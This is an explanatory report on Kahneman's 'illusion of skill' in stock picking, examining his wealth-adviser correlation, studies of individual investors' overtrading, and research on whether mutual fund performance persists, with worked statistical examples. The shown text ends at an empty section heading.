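# The illusion of skill: luck, stock picking and trust in expert forecasts

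## Kahneman's argument and the 25 wealth advisers

The illusion of skill is the belief that one's own ability produced results that came mostly from chance. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, applied the term to professional investors in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He argued that people who choose shares for a living owe their good and bad years mostly to luck, and that most of them do not know it. He drew on large studies of brokerage customers and mutual funds, and on a small case of his own. A firm that advised very wealthy clients gave him eight years of results for about 25 of its advisers, which let him check whether the same advisers did better than their colleagues year after year.

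### Picking stocks and ranking the pickers

Stock picking means buying the shares of particular companies in the expectation that they will do better than other shares. A market index, such as the S&P 500, tracks the combined value of a published list of shares. Investors can avoid picking by buying an index fund, which holds everything on the list, so the index is a natural benchmark for a stock picker. Suppose a picker's shares return 9% in a year when the index returns 8%. Her gross return, before costs, is one percentage point ahead of the benchmark. If fees and trading take 1.5 points, her client's net return is 7.5%, half a point behind.

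In 1984 Kahneman visited a Wall Street firm and asked an investment manager who buys the stock when he sells. The manager waved towards the window, apparently meaning someone much like himself. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, an article he adapted from the book, Kahneman (2011) recalls finding this odd, because buyer and seller know that they have the same information, yet one thinks the price is too low and the other thinks it is too high. According to the theory in Burton Malkiel's *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*, a share's price already reflects the available knowledge about the company, so nobody can expect to gain by trading on that knowledge. Kahneman thought this not quite right, because amateurs steadily lose money by trading, as his former student Terrance Odean found, and professionals collect some of what the amateurs lose. But he held that few professionals, if any,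 can beat the market consistently.

One good year cannot show whether a professional is among those few, because luck produces good years too. Kahneman therefore tests for persistence, which means that people who did well in one period tend to do well in the next. If the differences between people in any one year are entirely due to luck, their ranking reshuffles every year. The more the results depend on differences in skill, the more stable the ranking is. Golfers pass this test, as do orthodontists and fast toll collectors in Kahneman's examples.

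The year-to-year correlation measures how closely the advisers' rankings in one year match their rankings in another. It runs from −1 to 1. Two identical rankings have a correlation of 1, a ranking and its exact reverse have −1, and 0 means no relation. The example below ranks five invented advisers in one year and shows two possible rankings for the next.

| Adviser | Rank in year 1 | Year 2, if the order mostly holds | Year 2, if the order reshuffles |
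|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with year 1 | | .80 | .00 |

MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* gives the formula for the correlation in the bottom row as 1 − 6S/(N(N² − 1)), where S is the sum of the advisers' squared changes in rank and N is the number of advisers. When the order mostly holds, S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or .80. When it reshuffles, S is 20 and the correlation is zero. Even in the reshuffled case, though, Adviser A comes first and then second. Her own record would give her every reason to feel that she was good at her job, and she could learn otherwise only from the whole table.

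### The spreadsheet and the dinner

The firm had invited Kahneman to speak to its advisers, and he asked for data to prepare the talk. He received a spreadsheet with the yearly investment results of about 25 anonymous advisers over eight consecutive years. Each adviser's year-end bonus depended mainly on that year's results.

Kahneman ranked the advisers in each of the eight years and computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of years, 28 pairs in all. The average correlation was .01. He wrote that this looked like the outcome of a dice-rolling contest. He knew the research on the subject and had expected little consistency, but the result still surprised him.

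On the evening before the seminar, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler had dinner with some of the firm's top executives, who set the bonuses, and asked them to guess the year-to-year correlation. The executives smiled and answered "not very high" and "performance certainly fluctuates", but none of them expected zero. Kahneman and Thaler then told them that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill, at least in building portfolios. Nobody disputed the analysis, and dinner continued calmly. The advisers reacted just as mildly the next morning. One of the executives later drove Kahneman to the airport and told him, a little defensively, "I have done very well for the firm", and that no one could take that away from him. Kahneman smiled and said nothing, but thought that he had taken it away that morning.

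Kahneman tells the story from his own side. He was "quite sure" that the firm ignored the finding and carried on as before, but he does not report checking. The remark in the car can also be read more kindly. The firm sold advice and other services to rich people, and an executive can do very well for such a business by winning and keeping clients, however their shares perform. Kahneman's own qualification about building portfolios allows for that. Still, the CFA Institute's *Daniel Kahneman* (2011), a blog post from the professional body for investment analysts, retold the case without objection and asked whom a client can trust.

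### Why the number changed nothing

Kahneman had once felt this kind of confidence himself. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he helped select candidates for officer training. In one exercise, eight soldiers who did not know each other and wore no badges of rank had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high, without the log or any of the men touching the wall. If the log touched the ground, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and felt they were seeing each man's true nature. They then forecast, with little hesitation, how each man would do as an officer.

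Every few months the officer school reported how earlier candidates had performed, and the assessors' forecasts proved nearly worthless. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein called the forecasts' validity "negligible" in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The assessors were discouraged for a while, but when they watched the next group of soldiers lift the log, they felt just as able to judge them. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, in which people stay confident in a judgment even though they know that such judgments predict poorly. He compared it to a visual illusion, which still looks real to people who know it is an illusion.

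The army assessors had repeatedly been told that their predictions were poor, but nobody at the wealth advisers' firm seems to have computed a correlation before Kahneman did. Until the dinner, people at the firm had an excusable illusion of skill. If they really did go on exactly as before, they then had an illusion of validity as well.

Kahneman explains both by arguing that people feel confident in a judgment when the story behind it is coherent and comes easily to mind, which can happen with very little evidence. Seeing a soldier lead his group over the wall suggested a coherent story about leadership, although he may have led because he happened to be standing near the wall. A general statistic about other forecasts does not change that story, so people remain just as confident.

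Stock pickers also spend hours on difficult work that they do well, which the army assessors mostly did not. Kahneman calls this the most potent psychological cause of the illusion, in a passage of the book reprinted in Hopkins (2021), *Daniel Kahneman*. Stock pickers study economic forecasts, read balance sheets, and assess a company's managers and competitors. This work takes long training, and they are right to think they are good at it. But an adviser who correctly judges a company to be excellent can still lose money on its shares if everyone else already knew and the price had risen. To profit, the adviser has to know whether the price already reflects the information, and Kahneman thought traders apparently lack the skill to tell. In a 2019 keynote excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Daniel Kahneman*, he still called it "very doubtful" that anyone can develop expertise in picking stocks.

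Colleagues also reinforce advisers' belief in their own skill. The Skeptic's Dictionary entry *illusion of skill* quotes Kahneman's line that people can keep faith in any proposition, however absurd, when sustained by a "community of like-minded believers". Independent Investor's *The Many Illusionists of the Investment World* (2012) adds that the profession's increasingly demanding qualifications and entry requirements give members another reason to think they must know something. The firm's management also paid the top-ranked advisers a bonus every year, and few of them would have put their ranking down to chance.

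### How much weight the .01 can bear

Kahneman's article describes the army forecasts in one place as slightly better than blind guesses and in another as unrelated to the truth. That difference hardly mattered for the army, but it matters a good deal for the advisers, because he rounds a correlation of .01 to zero and concludes that the stability that would reveal differences in skill "was not to be found". With only 25 advisers, a small but real correlation could go undetected.

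The average correlation of .01 does not rule out a true year-to-year correlation of up to roughly .09. Two unrelated rankings will usually show a correlation a little above or below zero by chance. MathWorld gives the variance of these chance correlations as 1/(N − 1). For 25 advisers that is 1/24, and its square root, the standard error, is about .20. A single pair of years could thus easily show a correlation of .2 or −.3 even if the rankings were unrelated. Averaging 28 pairs divides the standard error by the square root of 28, to about .04, so two standard errors either side of .01 reach from about −.07 to .09. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, since lasting differences between advisers would make the errors in the 28 correlations related, and averaging would then remove less of the error.

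A correlation of .05 sounds like nothing, and over one year it nearly is. Over eight years it is not. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Hilden, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *How many days are needed?*, use to work out how long people must wear a fitness tracker, converts the reliability of one measurement into the reliability of an average of several. For eight years and a true correlation r between any two of them, the share of the variation in eight-year averages that reflects lasting differences between people is

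8r / (1 + 7r).

A correlation of .05 gives .40/1.35, or about 30%. A correlation of .09 gives 44%, and the observed .01 gives about 7%. The application to the advisers is this report's own calculation, not Kahneman's.

The firm paid bonuses on a single year's score, and with a true correlation of .05, about 95% of the variation in a single year's ranking is noise. Kahneman's charge that the firm was rewarding luck therefore holds at every value in that range. The executives' guesses were also wrong if by "not very high" they meant something like .3, which is much too high to fit an average of .01. But the data are too thin to show that the advisers did not differ in skill at all. Econlib's *Daniel Kahneman* (2011), a reply to the book, illustrates the problem with a game. A player who finds the best move 70% of the time will often lose a single exchange to one who finds it 65% of the time,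 but will very probably come out ahead over a long sequence of moves. Similarly, a client might have learned something from the advisers' eight-year averages that a single year's results could not show.

None of this is evidence that the advisers had skill. A correlation of zero fits the data at least as well as .05, and the 30% depends on assumptions that favor a high figure. The formula assumes that each person's true level is constant and that yearly deviations are independent. Hilden and colleagues checked it against months of tracker data and found that this conventional method can substantially overstate how reliable an average is. Advisers change their methods and clients over eight years, so their averages may well be less reliable than the formula implies.

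No one can rerun the test either, because Kahneman never published the spreadsheet or named the firm. He did not say whether the scores were gross or net, or whether the firm adjusted them for the risks each adviser took. An adviser also had to stay eight years to have eight scores. If the firm had already dismissed its worst stock pickers, those who remained would have been more alike than the people it originally hired, and that alone would have lowered the correlation between their scores in different years.

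Kahneman's argument has a larger limitation that would remain even with perfect data. He calls persistence the diagnostic for "the existence of any skill", but it only detects differences in skill. Twenty-five equally fast runners would also finish in a new order every race. A comment printed in *The illusion of skill* (Hsu, 2011) makes this distinction correctly, saying that luck may account for most of the differences between highly trained professionals, but that this doesn't make their training worthless. A reader of the CFA Institute post suggested, less flatteringly, that the advisers got the same results because they copied one another. Either equal skill or copying would produce a correlation near zero.

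The distinction matters little for pay. If the highest earners choose no better than their average colleagues, as Hsu observed, cheaper people could replace them without loss. But the distinction matters a lot to the firm's clients, who could have bought an index fund instead. Subtracting the index's return from every adviser's score would not change the ranking, so the correlation would be .01 whether all 25 had beaten the market or all had trailed it.

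## Brokerage customers who traded too much

In *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (1999), Odean followed the trades in 10,000 randomly chosen customer accounts at a nationwide discount brokerage from 1987 to 1993. He knew both what these amateur investors bought and what they sold, so he could judge them more directly than Kahneman had judged the advisers. Brokers who give advice can talk clients into needless trades to earn commissions, but a discount broker carries out orders without recommending any, so these customers had made their own decisions.

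### The stocks they bought and the stocks they sold

The customers made 49,948 purchases and 47,535 sales of shares for which Odean had daily returns. Over the next year, the stocks they bought returned 5.69% on average and the stocks they sold returned 9.00%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points before any costs. The gap was 1.4 points after four months and still 3.3 after two years.

Odean counted two costs of trading, commissions and the bid-ask spread. Commissions averaged 2.23% on a purchase and 2.76% on a sale. The spread, which is the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the lower price at which she can sell it, he put at 0.94%. Selling one stock and buying another therefore cost about 5.9%. The new stock had to beat the old one by that much for the investor to break even, but on average it trailed by more than three percentage points.

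Suppose a customer holds $10,000 of one stock and switches to another at these average figures. Costs take $590, and the remaining $9,410 grows by 5.69% to about $9,945. If she had kept the first stock, she would have $10,900, so the switch cost her about $955. The worse stock accounts for $331 of that, and the rest is the $590 in costs and the growth she would have earned on it. But Odean's average counts small trades as heavily as large ones, and commissions took a larger share of small trades. Weighted by value, commissions were about 0.9% on purchases and 0.8% on sales. At those rates she loses about $610, and the worse stock accounts for more than half.

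Odean designed the comparison to separate two mistakes. The first is overrating how precise one's information is. An investor who trusts a worthless tip will trade too often, but the tip is as likely to be right as wrong, so the stocks she buys should do about as well as the ones she sells, and at worst she loses her trading costs. The second is misreading what the information means, which can make the stocks she buys do worse than the ones she sells even before costs. Odean's result points to the second mistake, though the customers may well have made the first one too. To check whether chance could explain the gap, he replaced each stock with a random one of similar size and valuation, kept the original trading dates, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random stocks almost never produced so large a gap.

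People also sell shares for reasons other than trying to beat the market, such as to raise cash, claim a tax loss, or spread or reduce their risk. Odean removed most of these trades by keeping only cases where a customer sold a complete holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought stock in a company no larger than the one sold. If these other motives had caused the one-year gap, it should have shrunk, but it widened to 5.8 points.

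Odean could only conjecture about what the customers misread. Nobody can study 10,000 stocks, so people tend to consider those in the news. These customers bought stocks whose prices had recently moved a lot in either direction. Some may have bought rising stocks just as the rise was ending, in which case their mistake may have been to follow the crowd too late, not to misjudge each company.

The customers were also unlikely to notice the problem, since few people look up a stock they sold a year ago to see how it has done since. They tended to sell stocks that had gained and keep those that had lost, so anyone who counted only the gains she had cashed in would have thought she was doing well. The market rose over the period, and Odean supposed that most of them were happy to have been in it.

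### What frequent trading cost

A study of trades cannot show how whole portfolios performed, so Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, calculated the returns of 66,465 households with other accounts at the same brokerage from 1991 to 1996. They sorted the households into fifths by turnover, the share of a portfolio its owner replaces in a given period. To get net returns, they subtracted commissions and the bid-ask spread, including any effect the trade itself had on the price.

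| | Turnover per year | Gross return per year | Net return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active fifth | about 2% | 18.7% | 18.5% |
| Average household | over 75% | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| Most active fifth | over 250% | 18.5% to 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Market index | | 17.9% | |

Before costs, the households that traded most earned about the same returns as those that hardly traded. After costs, they earned about seven percentage points a year less, and trading costs account for a gap of that size. These households replaced their whole portfolio more than two and a half times a year. A round trip, meaning a purchase and a later sale, cost about 2.4% when weighted by value and about 4% when every trade over $1,000 counted equally. At those rates, trading cost them roughly six to ten percentage points a year.

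Poor stock choices accounted for less of the loss than trading costs did. Barber and Odean also compared each household's return with what it would have earned by keeping the portfolio it held at the start of the year. The most active fifth fell short by about seven percentage points a year after costs, but only about one point before costs. That one point is in the same direction as Odean's earlier finding, but it could be due to chance.

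The most active households did not have higher gross returns than the others. If they had been trading rationally, they should have, because rational investors would pay for extra trading only if they expected to earn the money back. Taxes can't explain much of the trading either. Selling a losing stock can reduce a tax bill, but not in a retirement account that is exempt from yearly tax, and households still turned over about 68% of their stocks a year in those accounts.

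Kahneman used this research in his case against professional stock pickers, but it is not evidence that their results are random. If stock picking were pure luck, the stocks that Odean's sample of customers bought would have done about as well as the ones they sold. The stocks they bought did reliably worse, and luck does not produce a consistent loss across nearly 100,000 trades. The customers were also amateurs, and whoever took the other side of their trades gained from their poor choices.

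Results also varied widely between households. After costs, 43.4% of the households beat the market, and a quarter beat it by more than six percentage points a year. Some of them may have been skilled, but with tens of thousands of households, luck alone would have produced many winners.

### Were they overconfident?

Barber and Odean inferred overconfidence from the fact that people kept making trades that did not pay; neither study measured anyone's confidence. In *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001), they used sex as a sign of overconfidence that did not depend on the trading itself, because psychologists had found that men are more confident than women in areas such as finance. If overconfidence drives trading, men should trade more than women and lose more money as a result.

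In a study of more than 35,000 brokerage households, men's turnover was 45% higher than women's. Trading reduced men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72, a difference of 0.94 before rounding. Women still lost nearly two-thirds as much as men, so most of the loss had little to do with the difference between the sexes. According to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, a press release about the study's working paper, 62.5% of men and 47.8% of women in a subsample reported good or extensive investment experience. That gap could reflect male overconfidence, or the men may have had more experience.

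Men also differ from women in their taste for risk and novelty, which psychologists call sensation seeking. In *Sensation Seeking, Overconfidence, and Trading Activity*, Grinblatt and Keloharju (2009) used Finnish records to separate this trait from overconfidence. They measured sensation seeking by speeding convictions. To measure overconfidence, they took each man's self-confidence score from the psychological test that Finnish men take when they begin military service, and subtracted the part that his competence could explain.

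Both traits were associated with more trades. But Grinblatt and Keloharju found no relation between overconfidence and turnover, the measure that Barber and Odean had linked to poor returns. This weakens the overconfidence account but doesn't refute it, because most of the men took the test at 19 or 20, many years before the trades, and a noisy measure can easily miss a real relation. Still, the thrill of trading is a serious rival explanation. When Taiwan introduced a national lottery, trading on its stock exchange fell by about a quarter, which is hard to explain if people trade only because they overrate their judgment.

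Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2023) raised broader objections to the 2000 study in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had cited the study in support of new rules. They pointed out that the households all came from one broker, that too many were in the western states, and that the data predated cheap online trading. They also reported that a model of rational households with trading costs could reproduce the finding that the most active traders earn the lowest net returns.

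The objection about a single broker is fairly weak, because the study mainly compares active and inactive customers of that same broker. The age of the data is a better objection, since commissions have fallen so far. The rational model, if it holds up, would change the explanation of the losses but not their size. But the letter came with a 2010 paper in which Bonaparte and Cooper used a similar model and found that neither rational households nor several kinds of overconfident ones matched the facts, so the cause of the trading is much less certain than the losses it produced.

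### The day traders who kept winning

Barber, Odean and two colleagues avoided relying on one broker's customers by using the Taiwan stock exchange's trading records for the entire market from 1995 to 1999. They found that trading lowered individual investors' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year. These investors' total losses exceeded 2% of Taiwan's annual economic output.

In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) then used the records for 1992 to 2006 to look for individuals who could do better. They studied day traders, who buy and sell the same stock on the same day. About 277,000 people a year did this on a substantial scale, and in a typical year about 55,000 of them (20%) made a profit after costs. To find out how many of these winners were merely lucky, the researchers tested whether the same people did well from one year to the next,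 as Kahneman had with the advisers.

The 500 best traders of one year earned 0.61% a day before costs the following year, and 0.38% after a tax on sales and a heavily discounted commission. Even at the highest commission the exchange allowed, they earned 0.24% a day. The tens of thousands who had lost money in the first year kept losing. But only about the top 4,000, fewer than 1% of all day traders, reliably made a profit in the second year. Most of the 55,000 winners had probably been lucky, and any of them who credited talent had an illusion of skill.

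The top 500 are still hard to reconcile with Kahneman's doubt that anyone can develop expertise in picking stocks. Their success may not carry over to people who hold shares for years, since day traders make many more decisions and see the results within hours. Judgment may not explain all of their success either. The winners did especially well around earnings announcements and in stocks that are hard to value, and Barber and colleagues concluded that they either had private information or reacted early to public news. A trader with good inside sources could produce a very persistent record.

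### Trading without commissions

Many brokers now charge no commission, which removes the largest cost in the American studies. Researchers interviewed by East Carolina University (2024) found that the change had substantially reduced what retail investors pay in total to trade. Investors still pay the spread, which is the gap between the buying and selling prices. My Money Blog gives the example of a share that an investor buys for $100 and can immediately sell for only $99.95. That spread costs $5 on $10,000, compared with the $590 that the customer in the earlier example paid. But if she still chose shares as badly as Odean's customers did, she would also lose the $331.

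Robinhood, which pioneered commission-free trading on a phone app, offers a partial test. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, used counts of how many Robinhood customers held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. Each day they picked out the 0.5% of stocks whose number of holders had jumped the most, usually about ten. Over the next month these stocks did 4.7% worse than standard models would predict. But Robinhood customers as a group did not reliably underperform, a conclusion the economist Ivo Welch also reached. Crowding into a popular stock hurt returns, but the overall penalty for trading may have largely disappeared. Because the counts don't track individuals, they can't be used to determine whether the busiest customers did worse than the others.

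Cheaper trading can also lead people to trade more. In April 2017, Taiwan halved its tax on day trades from 0.3% to 0.15%. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) describes how Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin followed 14,000 accounts that had been used for day trading, for a few months before and after the cut. If investors had not changed their behavior, the saving should have raised the average portfolio's return by more than 1%, but the return fell by 0.8%.

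Day trading in these accounts rose by 30%, while their other trading, which the cut did not apply to, changed much less, so the lower tax probably caused the increase. The investors with the smallest accounts, who typically lost money on each trade, increased their day trading by 45%, and those with the largest by 22%. People also seem to have traded more carelessly. They placed more orders at round prices and left more orders unattended, and on average they kept only about 0.10 of the 0.15 points the tax cut saved them on each dollar traded. Chen and Lin estimate that the less sophisticated investors' annual losses rose from about 6% of their portfolios before the cut to about 9% after it.

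## Mutual funds and whether winners keep winning

A mutual fund pools the money of many clients and pays a professional manager to invest it. Thousands of funds publish their returns, so they offer a much larger test of professional stock picking than Kahneman's 25 advisers. In the *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* for year-end 2025, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues checked whether the best American funds stayed among the best. They work for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which sells the indexes that index funds follow, so their employer gains when investors give up on stock pickers. But they also publish detailed tables with evidence on both sides.

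### The scorecard for 2025

In 2021, 334 funds that buy shares in large companies ranked in the top half of their category. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed there in each of the next four years. If every year were a coin toss, about 21 (6.25%) would have done so. Of the 505 funds in the top quarter of all American stock funds, none stayed there for four more years, though about two would have by chance. Ganti and colleagues take the large-company result as evidence that success tends to come from luck.

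Both shortfalls could easily be due to chance. Coin tosses would leave 15 or fewer funds about one time in nine, and none instead of two about one time in seven. Three of 124 small-company funds stayed in the top quarter of their category, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. Over a shorter period, the large-company funds look skilled. Of those in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for two more years, compared with 25% expected by chance.

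These results would make sense if something reversed the rankings around the start of 2023. Of the 334 large-company funds, 196 were still in the top half in 2022, more than the 167 expected by chance. A year later only 23 of the 196 remained, compared with an expected 98. The reversal also appears over three-year periods. Nearly half of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022 rose to the top quarter for 2023 to 2025. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a reversal, and it is hard to believe that most of the good managers lost their skill in the same year.

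### Style, closures and the 50% yardstick

A more likely explanation is style, the kind of stock a fund holds. Some managers buy growth stocks, which are expensive because investors expect the companies to expand, and others buy value stocks, which are cheap relative to the companies' assets. When one kind does well, the funds that hold it rise together, whoever runs them. The small-company funds show how strong this shared movement can be.

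| Small-company funds, 2016 to 2020 | Top quarter, 2021 to 2025 | Second | Third | Bottom quarter | Closed or merged | Changed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 3% | 1% | 16% | 58% | 11% | 12% |
| Bottom quarter | 31% | 19% | 4% | 0% | 25% | 21% |

Of the 113 funds that began in the top quarter, 88 were still in the category at the end. If luck had been independent from one period to the next, about 22 of those 88 would have finished in the bottom quarter, but 66 did. None of the funds that began in the bottom quarter finished there. Neither lasting skill nor independent luck can explain these results. A market swing from one investing style to another would produce them, but this is an inference because the scorecard does not separate growth funds from value funds.

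Shared styles also make coin tosses a poor comparison, because hundreds of funds that hold similar stocks amount to far fewer separate bets. Chance alone can therefore produce a repeat rate of 49% in one period and 4.5% in another. A count of repeat winners is weak evidence for or against skill unless each fund is compared with others of its own style.

The scorecard also sets its benchmark for chance too high. Ganti and colleagues write that if performance were random, half of the winners in one five-year period should win again in the next, but a fund that closes or changes category cannot win again. Only 40% of the large-company funds in the top half for 2016 to 2020 repeated, but a quarter of the original group had closed, merged or moved to another category. Of those that remained, 53% repeated, while 42% of the remaining funds from the bottom half rose to the top half. This is weak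 persistence, if anything, though investment style could have caused it. In the small-company category, only 20% of winners repeated, even after excluding those that had closed, merged or moved.

Closures can also mislead in the other direction. Over five years, 23% of the bottom-quarter funds closed or merged, against 10% of those in the top quarter. A researcher who studied only surviving funds would therefore miss many of the worst, and this survivorship bias would make professionals as a group look better than they were. S&P avoids the bias by starting from every fund that an investor could have bought at the time.

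### Comparing funds with their own style

In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) dealt with both problems. He collected records for 1,892 American stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including the nearly one-third that had closed by the end. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the past year, then followed each group for another year. He used returns after funds' expenses and trading costs, but before sales charges. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 24 percentage points in the year used for ranking, and by about 8 points in the following year.

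To find out why, Carhart compared each group with a benchmark that had the same mix of styles. In simplified form, his model is

fund return − Treasury bill return = alpha + b × market + s × size + v × value + m × momentum + error.

The market term is the return of the whole stock market minus that of Treasury bills, which are nearly riskless short-term government debt. Size is the return of small companies' shares minus that of large companies' shares, and value is the return of value stocks minus that of growth stocks. Momentum is the return of the stocks that rose most over the past year minus that of the stocks that did worst. The benchmark includes it because recent winners have tended to keep rising. The coefficients b, s, v and m measure how strongly a fund moves with each of these four returns. Alpha is the average return that the benchmark does not explain. Suppose small companies'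 shares return 12%, the market returns 8% and a small-company fund returns 11%. The fund has beaten the market by three percentage points, but a client could have done better by buying small companies' shares.

Momentum accounted for almost half of the gap between last year's best and worst funds. Carhart concluded that the best funds mostly happened to own stocks that had risen, and still owned them as the rise continued, rather than pursuing momentum on purpose. After he allowed for all the styles, most of the remaining gap was between the worst tenth of funds and the next-worst tenth. The worst tenth had unusually high expenses and traded a lot, but this did not fully explain their continued poor performance. Among the other funds, styles and costs explained nearly all of the persistence.

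Choi and Zhao (2020), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2018. The table shows the lead of the top tenth of funds over the bottom tenth in the year after the ranking, in percentage points a month.

| | Return | Alpha, market only | Alpha, all four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carhart, 1963 to 1993 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Choi and Zhao, 1963 to 1993 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
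| Choi and Zhao, 1994 to 2018 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.03 |

In the later period, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. Value and momentum stocks had become less profitable, the previous year's winners held somewhat less of them, and the winners also did worse relative to their own styles. The gap of 0.23 is still nearly 3 points a year, and a gap about as large as Carhart's is consistent with the data. But the figure in the last column, which comes closer to measuring stock picking, is almost exactly zero.

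### How much skill could the noise hide?

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) object to persistence tests because a year's ranking may be too noisy to reveal skill even if it exists. They instead used the whole records of 3,156 funds between 1984 and 2006 to test whether the funds' alphas differed more than they would by luck alone.

To see what alphas luck alone would produce, they subtracted each fund's measured alpha from its monthly returns, leaving funds with realistic ups and downs but a true alpha of zero. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and calculated every fund's alpha for those months. They did this 10,000 times and compared the simulated alphas with the real ones, adjusting for how precisely they could measure each fund's alpha.

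After expenses, a true alpha of zero means that a manager has just enough skill to cover her costs. Most real funds did worse than that. Even a fund that ranked above 90% of the others and beat its benchmark by more than 3.3 points a year was unimpressive by this standard, because the fund at the same rank did better in about 90% of the simulations. Most managers near that rank had probably been lucky, although their clients would have had good reason to think them brilliant.

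Fama and French then added back the expenses that funds report, though not their trading costs. Both the best and the worst funds were now more extreme than luck could easily explain. The results were consistent with true alphas centered on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. About one manager in six would then have a true alpha above 1.25%, and about one in forty above 2.5%. Larger funds seemed to show less skill at the top, with a standard deviation nearer 0.75%.

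So some skill probably exists, but it is small compared with the luck in a single year. Suppose luck moves a typical fund's result by 6 percentage points a year around its true alpha. The 6% is an assumption, not Fama and French's figure. If a manager's true alpha stays the same and each year's luck is independent, the expected year-to-year correlation is the variance of true alpha divided by the total variance:

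1.25² / (1.25² + 6²) = 1.56 / 37.56 ≈ .04.

A correlation of .04 is well within the sampling error around Kahneman's .01. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites research that attributes about 92% of the differences between funds to noise, which would correspond to a correlation of about .08. Even if managers differed in skill by these amounts, their rankings would still look almost completely reshuffled each year.

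Longer records separate skill from luck only slowly, because the luck in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, a rule that Cochrane uses to explain Fama and French's method in his teaching notes. To pass the test, a manager with a true alpha of 1.25% needs a record long enough for that alpha to be about twice its standard error, which is 6/√T after T years. Solving 1.25 = 2 × 6/√T gives T = (12/1.25)², or about 90 years. Even then, bad luck would pull her measured alpha below the threshold about half the time.

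With noise of 4% the wait falls to about 40 years, but a fund that close to its benchmark usually has less room to earn alpha. If the manager charges a 1% fee, her client's alpha is 0.25%, and confirming that would take about 2,300 years. Fama and French could detect skill sooner only because they had thousands of funds. They could infer that some managers were skilled, but could not tell them apart from unskilled managers who had been lucky.

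Their test may also have missed some of that skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried it on simulated data in which 5% of the funds were truly skilled after fees. In one set of simulations, the test failed to detect any skill at least 85% of the time. Funds with short histories caused the problem. A random draw of months might include only a few from such a fund's life, and a few months can easily produce an extreme result. The test therefore overestimated how well funds could do by luck alone, and real funds had to perform too well to count as skilled.

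An earlier test by Kosowski and colleagues, which had found many skilled managers, had the opposite fault of detecting skill too often. When Harvey and Liu constructed data in which no fund had skill, some versions of that test still found it about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. With a corrected method, Harvey and Liu found more evidence of skill than one of the earlier studies and less than the other. The flaw they identified in the other study, exaggerating luck, probably also makes the 1.25% estimate a little low, since it leaves less for skill to explain.

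### Where a skilled manager's gains go

Persistence may be a poor test of skill even if returns contain very little noise. Berk and Green (2004) argue in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that investors remove the persistence by moving their money to good managers. A manager who does well attracts new clients, and a larger fund is harder to run well. Her bigger trades push prices against her, and she has to find more good ideas or put more money into each one.

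Suppose a manager could beat her benchmark by 4 percentage points on a very small sum, but her advantage shrinks by one point for every $100 million she manages. She charges a 1% fee. New clients expect to gain as long as her advantage exceeds the fee, so they keep investing until the fund reaches $300 million. At that size her advantage is 1%, the same as the fee, and she collects $3 million a year. A better manager who starts with an advantage of 6 points ends up with $500 million and collects $5 million a year. Clients of both can then expect to match the benchmark after fees, and any difference in their returns from then on is luck. A researcher who ranked the two funds by their clients' returns would find no persistence, even though one manager is more skilled.

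If this is right, Kahneman's diagnostic can miss differences in skill among mutual fund managers. The argument applies less clearly to the advisers he studied. It would require their clients to have moved money to the better advisers until the extra money wiped out those advisers' advantage, and he doesn't report that this happened.

Berk and van Binsbergen, in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, therefore measure skill in dollars. They take a fund's return before fees, subtract its benchmark's return, and multiply the difference by the size of the fund. Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million, or less than $1 million a month. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund eventually held more than $10 billion, and he was adding over $20 million a month,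 more than twenty times as much as in the early years.

Across 5,974 funds from 1977 to 2011, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars. This average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer. If each fund counts once, the average is about $1.7 million. A few large successes raise both figures. The median fund lost money by this measure, and only 43% of funds added any. About 40% of the $3.2 million came from spreading clients' money over many stocks, which an index fund also does.

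The differences between funds lasted. Berk and van Binsbergen sorted funds by how reliably they had added value in the past, then followed them for three to ten years. The top tenth added more than the bottom tenth in 54% to 62% of the later months, depending on the period. At nine and ten years that lead could be due to chance, but the top tenth's gains were still reliably above zero. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody has skill, though a client would hardly notice a lead in 55 months out of 100.

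### Skill without a gain for the client

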